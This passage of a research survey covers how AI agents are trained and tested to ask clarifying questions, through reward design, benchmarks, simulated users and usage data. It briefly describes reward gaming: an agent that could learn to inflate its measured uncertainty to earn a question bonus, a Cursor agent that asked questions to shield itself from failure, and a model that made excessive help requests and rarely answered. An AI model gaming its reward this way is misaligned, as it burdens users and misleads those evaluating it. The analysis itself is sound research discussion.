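With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the agent asks 60 extra questions to complete about one more task. At 0.40, it guesses on the doubtful requests and fails on nine of the 30. A penalty of 0.10 suits the shared folder when a mistake does ten times as much harm as a question. If the user can undo the mistake and it does only twice as much harm as a question, the right penalty is 0.50. An agent trained with one penalty for all tasks therefore asks too many questions about harmless choices and too few about irreversible ones. Giving worse mistakes a lower reward would correct this, but someone has to judge how bad each mistake is.

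Even with a sensible penalty for asking, learning from this reward can be slow. Suppose GRPO samples four attempts at the folder task with c = 0.1. Two attempts ask and succeed, earning 0.9 each. The other two guess, and the lucky one earns 1 while the other earns 0. The mean reward is 0.7, so the attempts that ask get an advantage of 0.2 each, the lucky guess gets 0.3 and the bad guess gets −0.7. GRPO therefore reinforces the lucky guess most strongly in this group, and it favors asking only over many groups.

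Training also can't reward questions that the agent never asks. If the agent asks a question in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a question only about 8% of the time. Social meta-learning deals with this by adding questions to example conversations before reinforcement learning begins. Another option is to reward good questions directly.

### Household agents that earn a bonus for useful questions

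Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, used such a bonus to train agents in simulated homes. A user says "bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", but the home contains several cups. The agent sees only what its camera shows, so it has to explore, find the candidates and narrow them down with yes-or-no questions about appearance, location or size. At each step it receives the reward

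r = r₁·(success) + r₂·(subgoal reached) + r₃·(useful question) − r₄·(question over budget) − r₅

Each item in brackets is 1 if it happens at that step and 0 otherwise, and r₅ is a small penalty applied at every step. The bonuses for useful questions add up to 1 over a task, so if the agent needs two questions, each can earn 0.5. The default budget is the smallest number of questions that identifies the object.

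Llama-3, a language model, identified useful sequences of questions in advance, using a full description of the home and information about which cup the user wanted. For example, if four cups of different colours are on the same table, it is useful to ask about colour but not whether the cup is on the table.

The table compares the full reward with simpler ones and with imitation of about 40,000 successful examples. New tasks need more questions than the training tasks. The last column is the number of questions the agent asked divided by the number it needed.

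| Training | Success, new homes | Success, new tasks | Questions asked per question needed, new homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Reward for subgoals | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |
| Imitation | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 |

When rewarded only at the end, the agent never learned to ask or to complete the task. It would have had to explore, ask, pick up the right cup and deliver it before earning anything. The full reward solved this problem. The small model trained with it also did far better than GPT-4o given camera images and no training, which succeeded 25.2% of the time in new homes.

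Despite the penalty, the agent asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained versions with a budget of up to four extra questions. These versions asked more and succeeded more often, so a developer could offer a version that asks less to users who dislike interruptions and one that asks more to users who mind mistakes more.

The useful-question bonus depends on a judge with access to what the user wants. A simulator can supply this information because the cup the user wants is set in the simulation. With real users, nobody has this information in advance, and a judge based on guesses could reward the agent for asking about the wrong things.

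### ProactiveBench: paying less for help than for a right answer

*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that read images ask for help when they can't see enough. For example, an object may be hidden behind blocks that the model can ask the user to move. In the multiple-choice version, the model can name the object, say that it doesn't know, or choose a suggestion that produces a better image. On average, the 22 models tested identified 79.8% of objects from a clear image, but only about 17.5% when they had to ask for one.

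Counting requests for help would have been misleading. When the researchers replaced the sensible suggestions with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a drawing, one model chose the irrelevant ones more often, 49% of the time compared with 37% for the sensible ones. It tended to avoid answering "I don't know" and was poor at identifying what would help. Telling models in the prompt that a suggestion might help raised average accuracy to 25.8%, but in 16% of cases they kept asking until they ran out of turns.

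De Min and colleagues then trained two small models with GRPO on drawings and photographs. A right answer earned 1, a valid request for help earned r and anything else earned 0. If the model has a probability p of naming the object correctly, it should ask when

p < r

With r = 0.5, the model should ask when it is less than 50% likely to be right. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B over all seven image sets.

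| Reward for asking | Accuracy | Requests for help per image |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.0% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 37.4% | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 38.6% | 1.2 |

When a request earned as much as a right answer, the same model made 15.1 requests per image and rarely answered. On one set of videos, its accuracy fell to 5.4%, compared with 55.6% when a request earned 0.75. The other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, reached 40.7% with equal rewards and made 3.7 requests. Equal rewards give a model no reason to prefer asking or answering, so the outcome may depend on its behavior before training.

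Both models beat OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 34.0%, except for Qwen with equal rewards. That comparison favours the small models, because they had been trained on this kind of test and o4-mini had not. Qwen's results on five sets of images absent from training are better evidence of learning: its average accuracy rose from about 12.5% to 34.6% with a reward of 0.5. Yet when blocks were in the way of an object, Qwen still hardly ever asked the user to move them. It scored 11.4% on those images, although it identified every object once the blocks were moved.

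Training also used single turns, so the agent received its reward for a valid request before anyone saw whether the new image helped. This works when every valid request produces a clearer image, but a user's reply to "can you tell me more?" may not add useful information.

### Questions from coding and research agents

When an agent repairs software, how much a question burdens the user depends on the person as well as the task. One programmer may be happy to discuss every choice, while another wants all the questions in a single message. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) account for this with a reward that combines the outcome of the task, the effort the agent's questions require and how well the agent keeps to the user's preferences. They train the agents with simulated users whose preferences they can set.

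The tests used SWE-Bench, which consists of problems in real software projects, and BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching through documents. The trained agents beat strong models, including GPT-5, by an average of 16.7 points, asked more targeted questions and adapted to preferences not seen in training. The untrained models had no practice with these users, so part of the lead probably comes from the trained agents' familiarity with the setting. A follow-up study with people by Sun and colleagues supported using feedback about the user's experience.

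Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions to avoid making risky edits, which shows why the reward should account for the effort of answering. Its reward ignored that effort (c = 0 in the formula above), and asking a question also protected the agent from the consequences of failure.

### Rewarding the outcome or the match with uncertainty

Most of these methods don't measure the model's uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues, STaR-GATE and CollabLLM score a question by what happens afterwards. ACT adds labels for ambiguity, and the household agents have a judge that knows the target. In ProactiveBench, the reward depends only on the reply. A model can still learn to act on its uncertainty under such rewards, because the best policy is to ask when a guess is likely to fail, but the rewards don't depend on whether it asked for that reason.

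Zhang and colleagues compared a model that learned when to ask from outcomes with one that relied on a separate signal. For the separate signal, they trained a second copy of Llama2 to predict when a question was necessary, and let it decide when the model that wrote the questions and answers should ask. The second copy agreed with people's labels of ambiguity 59.0% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the model that had learned from outcomes, but the final answers were slightly worse, with an F1 of 23.9 compared with 24.3. A model can do better by answering an ambiguous question directly if it couldn't use the clarification. Both rates of agreement are also poor, since asking every time would have agreed with the labels 59.8% of the time.

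Uncertainty was more useful for choosing what to practise on. In the same study, some training questions distinguished between answers that people had identified, and others between answers that Llama2 had given when sampled repeatedly. The second kind targets disagreement among Llama2's answers, which is close to what the entropy measures capture. When the models trained on only one kind, the second gave better final answers for Llama2 (28.3 versus 25.9) and slightly better ones for Llama3 and Gemma. Training on both kinds gave the best results for all three.

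CLAIM's results with entropy labels alone were mixed, and adding a judgement about missing information improved them. Together, these results favour using uncertainty to find requests worth training on, and using outcomes to judge whether a question was good.

Rewarding an agent for asking when its measured uncertainty is high also risks teaching it to inflate that measurement. If it gets a bonus for asking when its sampled plans disagree, it can learn to produce plans that disagree. An agent that was sure what to do with the contracts could learn to produce some plans that delete them and others that keep them, then get the bonus for a needless question. Measuring disagreement with a frozen copy of the model would remove this incentive, but the copy's uncertainty would become outdated as the agent learned.

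## How well agents ask, with simulated users and with people

To test how well an agent asks questions, researchers usually take a complete task with a checkable outcome, remove a fact the agent needs, and give that fact to someone the agent can question, usually a simulated user. In the folder example, the complete request would be "delete the old reports but keep anything signed". The agent would receive only "delete the old reports", and the simulated user would know to keep anything signed.

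The test compares three success rates: F with the full request, M with the fact missing and nobody to ask, and Q with the fact missing but questions allowed. Asking then recovers this share of the loss:

(Q − M) / (F − M)

If the rates are 80%, 50% and 65%, asking recovers half of the loss. Some studies instead report Q/F, which would be 81% here. That figure is higher because it includes tasks the agent could complete without asking.

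### Four tests with missing facts

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 reports of faults in real Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each report, then played the user, answering the agents' questions using only the original report. When the prompt required agents to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full reports (Q/F), and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The shortened reports had fewer code snippets and error messages than real users' vague reports, so their missing information should have been easier to notice.

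The other tests cover longer tasks. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed one or two facts from office work, software repair and tasks that combine several online tools, which produced 285 incomplete versions. They classified each omission by running agents on it:

- If every attempt failed, the omission was critical (121 versions).
- If some attempts succeeded and the results varied, it was divergent (94 versions).
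- If the agents reliably filled the gap themselves, it was benign (70 versions).

They discarded versions that had become a different but valid task. For example, removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear request for all users. Classifying versions by the agents' results avoids relying on a reader's opinion of what sounds vague, but the classes depend on which agents were used. A stronger model may correctly guess a missing fact that earlier models could not.

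The table gives the results for the 100 online-tool tasks. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Model | Full request | Fact missing | Questions allowed | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 55% |
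| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 43% |

Asking recovered roughly half of the loss. The loss may be somewhat overstated, because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that the first three models in the table had already solved at least once, which is also why those models score 100%.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions that require several linked web searches. The researchers made 463 of the steps ambiguous, for instance by describing a film so loosely that several films fit. A wrong guess at one step sends the later searches in the wrong direction. Without a reminder that the question might be ambiguous, the best model answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. Removing the ambiguity raised the accuracy of the five retested models by 27 to 40 percentage points.

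Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent has written records, but some are out of date, and only an "operator" knows today's facts. A solver, a program that finds the best plan by mathematical optimisation, calculates how much each missing fact h matters:

Δ_h = min_x max[ loss of plan x without h, loss of plan x with h ]

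The loss runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan nobody could carry out. Δ_h is the loss the safest plan could still incur when the agent doesn't know whether h holds. Like the value of information, it measures a fact by its effect on the decision, but it uses the worst case instead of the average.

One task is to choose the most profitable recipe for a candy factory, and only one of two outdated prices is worth asking about. The outdated price for glucose syrup makes the best profit look like $3,250 instead of $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so Δ_h is 0. The outdated price for maltose makes the profit look like $5,110 and also changes which recipe looks most profitable, so Δ_h is 0.093.

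### Not noticing the gap

Most agents don't ask questions unless prompted to. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a mix of full and shortened reports. In the table, a missed gap is a shortened report that the agent asked nothing about, and a needless question is a question about a full report.

| Model | Told it may ask: missed gaps | Told it may ask: needless questions | Told asking is critical: missed gaps | Told asking is critical: needless questions |
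|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Stronger wording mostly made Llama ask about everything, and it made DeepSeek ask less. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. These models are now old, but reminders had a similarly limited effect on the newer models in DiscoBench. A reminder raised their average F1 score for detecting ambiguity from 45% to 65%, but raised the share of correct final answers only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

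The type of gap also matters. In DiscoBench, agents often noticed a false statement in the question more easily, because the search results contradicted it. They had more trouble when several films or ranking criteria fitted the description, since nothing they found conflicted with their guess. The shared folder poses the same problem, because no file in it contradicts the assumption that contracts count as reports. Pu and colleagues similarly found that agents could have more trouble when a fact was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file" than when it was deleted, because the phrase often led them to a confident wrong guess.

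More searching was not a substitute for asking. Tao and colleagues compared what agents did at the same 146 ambiguous steps. Agents that guessed after little searching passed 56.5% of these steps, those that guessed after a lot of searching passed 51.9%, and those that searched and then asked passed 93.4%. Tao and colleagues take the repeated searches as a sign that the agent had noticed several candidates but did not ask about them. Harder steps may also lead to more searching, so the small difference between the two guessing groups is weak evidence that searching hurts. The advantage of asking is much larger, though the simulated user gave a clue written to settle the ambiguity.

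Coding agents overlook some kinds of missing information more than others. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) took what agents had worked out before writing code and compared it with a verified list of what they needed to know. The agents were most reliable on the purpose and scope of a request. Claude Code covered only 54.2% of the points about how the code should be structured, and Codex covered 42.0%.

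An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can state its assumptions and continue instead of stopping to ask. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies agents' behaviour on everyday tasks, separates agents that do this from those that continue and treat a guess as fact. Tests that record only whether the agent asked count both as failures to ask. But stating an assumption gives the user a chance to correct the agent before any damage happens, as when an agent reports, "I left the signed contracts in place because I wasn't sure they count as reports."

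### Asking about the wrong thing

Ask2Decide pairs facts that matter with similar facts that don't, to test whether agents choose useful questions. In a task on planning shared rides, "vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00" changes the best plan, but "vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40" does not. An agent can tell which fact matters only by working out how each would affect its plan. The table gives results from before the agent received any reaction to its first plan.

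| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Average loss | Average loss with all facts given | Useful facts learned | Look-alikes learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

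When the models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable. They could mostly solve the problems, but did not find out what they needed to know when facts were missing. The three models that asked regularly learned useful facts only slightly more often than similar facts that were not useful. This small preference is not firmly established, because each model attempted each task only once and the share of useful facts is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

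The preference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the look-alikes. It asked 11.2 questions per task there, more than on the small tasks, so asking more questions didn't help it choose better ones. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking candidate questions with the same solver that scores the plans, which would apply the value of information directly.

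One rule of the test makes asking harder than it would be at work. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so "are there any other constraints?" gets no useful answer. Tang and colleagues added the rule because otherwise one question could reveal every fact. But a real dispatcher asked that question might well mention the driver who has to be back by 10:00. The results measure how well agents reason about which facts matter, but probably understate how much an agent could learn from a helpful colleague.

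An agent that rarely asks can still ask good questions. In DiscoBench, without a reminder, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 89.5% of them helped it complete the step. MiniMax-M2.7 asked 0.61 per task, and 60.7% helped. Qwen's percentage is based on fewer than 20 questions, and these were perhaps about the most obvious gaps. It may not hold if Qwen asked more often.

Good questions also depend on what the user is likely to know. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2 often asked for code details that the person reporting a bug would not know. Llama asked broad questions, such as whether there were any workarounds, and learned little. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked about what they could not learn from it, such as how the program should behave.

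### Asking too much

The success rate alone doesn't show how much an agent bothers the user. On the online-tool tasks, asking questions raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 points each, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts and Sonnet in 73%, and Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question. Frequent asking was more useful on software repair, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in only 11% and gained nothing.

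Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when the user's time seems more valuable. They added a sentence about the user to Sonnet 4.5's instructions and measured how much being able to ask improved its partial progress on the online-tool tasks.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
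| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent asked the busy user less than half as many questions as the waiting user, and the gain fell by about a third. The agent was also selective, asking 0.99 questions per attempt when the omission was critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the omission was benign and the user was busy. A sentence in the prompt can therefore adjust the trade-off without retraining. The busy user still missed some useful questions, and Pu and colleagues did not measure whether the time saved was worth it.

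A language model checked the agents' questions for faults. It found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included a question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash more often asked too little, in 31% of such attempts. The most common fault was poor wording, mainly because agents put several questions into one message, though some users prefer that.

### Getting the answer and not using it

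An agent that asks the right question can still ignore the answer. When Qwen 3 Coder asked users which files to change, it often received the locations and then searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of the tasks where it had obtained file locations and 55% of those where it had not. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% with the locations and 38% without them. Each model's two figures come from different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the answer, but the repeated searches are direct evidence that Qwen didn't use the locations it was given.

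A lack of programming skill can look like a failure to use answers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information from users, yet Sonnet solved 39.6% of the tasks and Haiku 26.8%. Haiku also solved fewer tasks when it had the full report. Relative to their own full-report scores, the two models did about equally well, so the difference is mostly in programming ability.

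Ask2Decide separates these causes by giving the agent every fact at the start. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was then only 0.03, so it could use the facts once it had them. On the 17 larger tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 0.59 even with all the facts, so better questions alone would not have been enough.

The final result can also make an agent seem better at asking questions than it is. In Ask2Decide, the agent could revise a rejected plan twice. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash started with losses between 0.60 and 0.82 but ended between 0.42 and 0.45. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, and its loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62. The rejections gave the agents some of the information they should have asked for. This is acceptable when the user reviews a plan before the agent carries it out, but rejecting a deletion afterwards doesn't bring back the contracts.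 Tang and colleagues therefore use the first plan to judge how well an agent asks.

### What simulated users get wrong

All four tests relied mainly on simulated users, but Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. A standard simulated user, a language model given the facts and rules for answering, left out the correcting fact in only 7% of such replies.

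Suppose an agent submits a wrong plan and can revise it twice, receiving a reply before each revision. If each reply has a 93% chance of including the correcting fact, the agent has a 99.5% chance of receiving it before its last attempt. If each reply has a 57% chance, the agent's chance falls to 82%. An agent trained only with the first kind of user could learn to guess and wait for the correction, which would work less well with people.

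The actual difference in results was smaller, because an agent can also ask after a rejection. On the same 22 tasks, 7.6% of final plans were unworkable with people and 6.1% with the standard simulated user. But only 33% of first plans were unworkable with people, compared with 48% with the simulated user, possibly because people mentioned slightly more facts per reply. The simulated user therefore made the agent look worse at asking and slightly better at recovering after a rejection.

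To make simulation more realistic, Tang and colleagues built a second simulated user whose behaviour follows rates they observed in people, including how often people leave out the correcting fact. It left out that fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan, and its replies were about as short as people's. This similarity is partly built in, because the rates came from some of the same people's replies. When the researchers repeated part of the test with both simulated users, more than half of first plans were unworkable with each. The main finding, that agents plan badly when facts are missing, does not depend on which simulated user they used.

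The human operators were also playing a role. They were given written facts about someone else's work, a check of each plan, and optional hints. They also had to follow the rule about specific questions. A real dispatcher whose drivers are waiting might volunteer more information or lose patience sooner.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. It scored similarity to people out of 100, combining measures of communication style, information sharing, clarification, reactions to errors, task results and ratings. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulated user scored 76.0. Simulated customers gave complete information early and were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake,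 they tended to change course without complaint, while people pushed back. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

Simulated customers were worse at imitating how people talk than at predicting whether the agent would succeed. With GPT-4o as the customer, success rates differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points across difficulty levels, compared with 8.1 between different groups of people. Other simulated customers were less accurate. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success on τ-bench's retail tasks changed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Simulation underestimated agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones. It was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

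Differences of this size matter for the smaller results in this field. A training method that raises success by three points with one simulated user may have done so by teaching the agent that user's habits. STaR-GATE's advantage, for example, shrank when a different model played the user. The large drop in success when facts are missing is more reliable, because it appears with several simulated users and with people. Estimates of how much of that drop agents recover by asking are less certain, because a simulated user that always answers clearly makes questions look more valuable. If it also never gets annoyed, unnecessary questions look harmless.

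Newer tests still depend on simulation. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and seven other models on building 100 pieces of software from a client's incomplete requirements. It scores an agent's understanding of the requirements separately from its code, which helps to distinguish a failure to clarify from a failure to build. But GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models tested, also simulates the client and acts as judge. It may be better at answering its own questions, or may score its own work more favourably.

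### Questions and interruptions in ordinary use

Data from real work avoids these problems but doesn't record what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster with task complexity than users' interruptions did, and overall it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

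New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. The researchers interpret this as a shift from checking every action to intervening when something goes wrong. More interruptions don't necessarily mean more dissatisfaction, since experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

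The table gives the most common reasons for each kind of stop.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To clear up a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They could now continue without help | 7% |
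| To ask for passwords or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, on their own | 7% |
| To have an action approved first | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify an unclear request, though offering a choice between approaches can also bring out a preference the user had not mentioned. Nearly a third of users' interruptions supplied context or corrections. In some of these cases, Claude Code may have been wrong not to ask, while in others the user may have noticed the problem only after seeing the work. The counts of stops and interruptions don't show which cases are which.

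Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as its planning mode may affect how often it asks. Claude itself classified the reasons. The data covers one company's product, used mostly for programming, in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so the rise in questions on harder tasks may not apply to other agents.

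None of these figures measures how much users mind being asked. Pu and colleagues note that a question interrupts the person, delays the work and can reduce trust, but they count questions without quantifying these harms. Zhou and colleagues had participants rate the number of questions, the effort of answering them, efficiency and their willingness to use the agent again. When GPT-5.1 rated the agents in place of people, its overall scores were too high by 18% of the rating scale. τ-bench's automatic check of whether the task succeeded was also largely unrelated to how people judged the conversation, so an agent can pass the check and still annoy its user.

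The CollabLLM study is still the best evidence on how clarifying questions affect users' time. People finished faster with its trained assistant, but not with one that was only prompted to ask.
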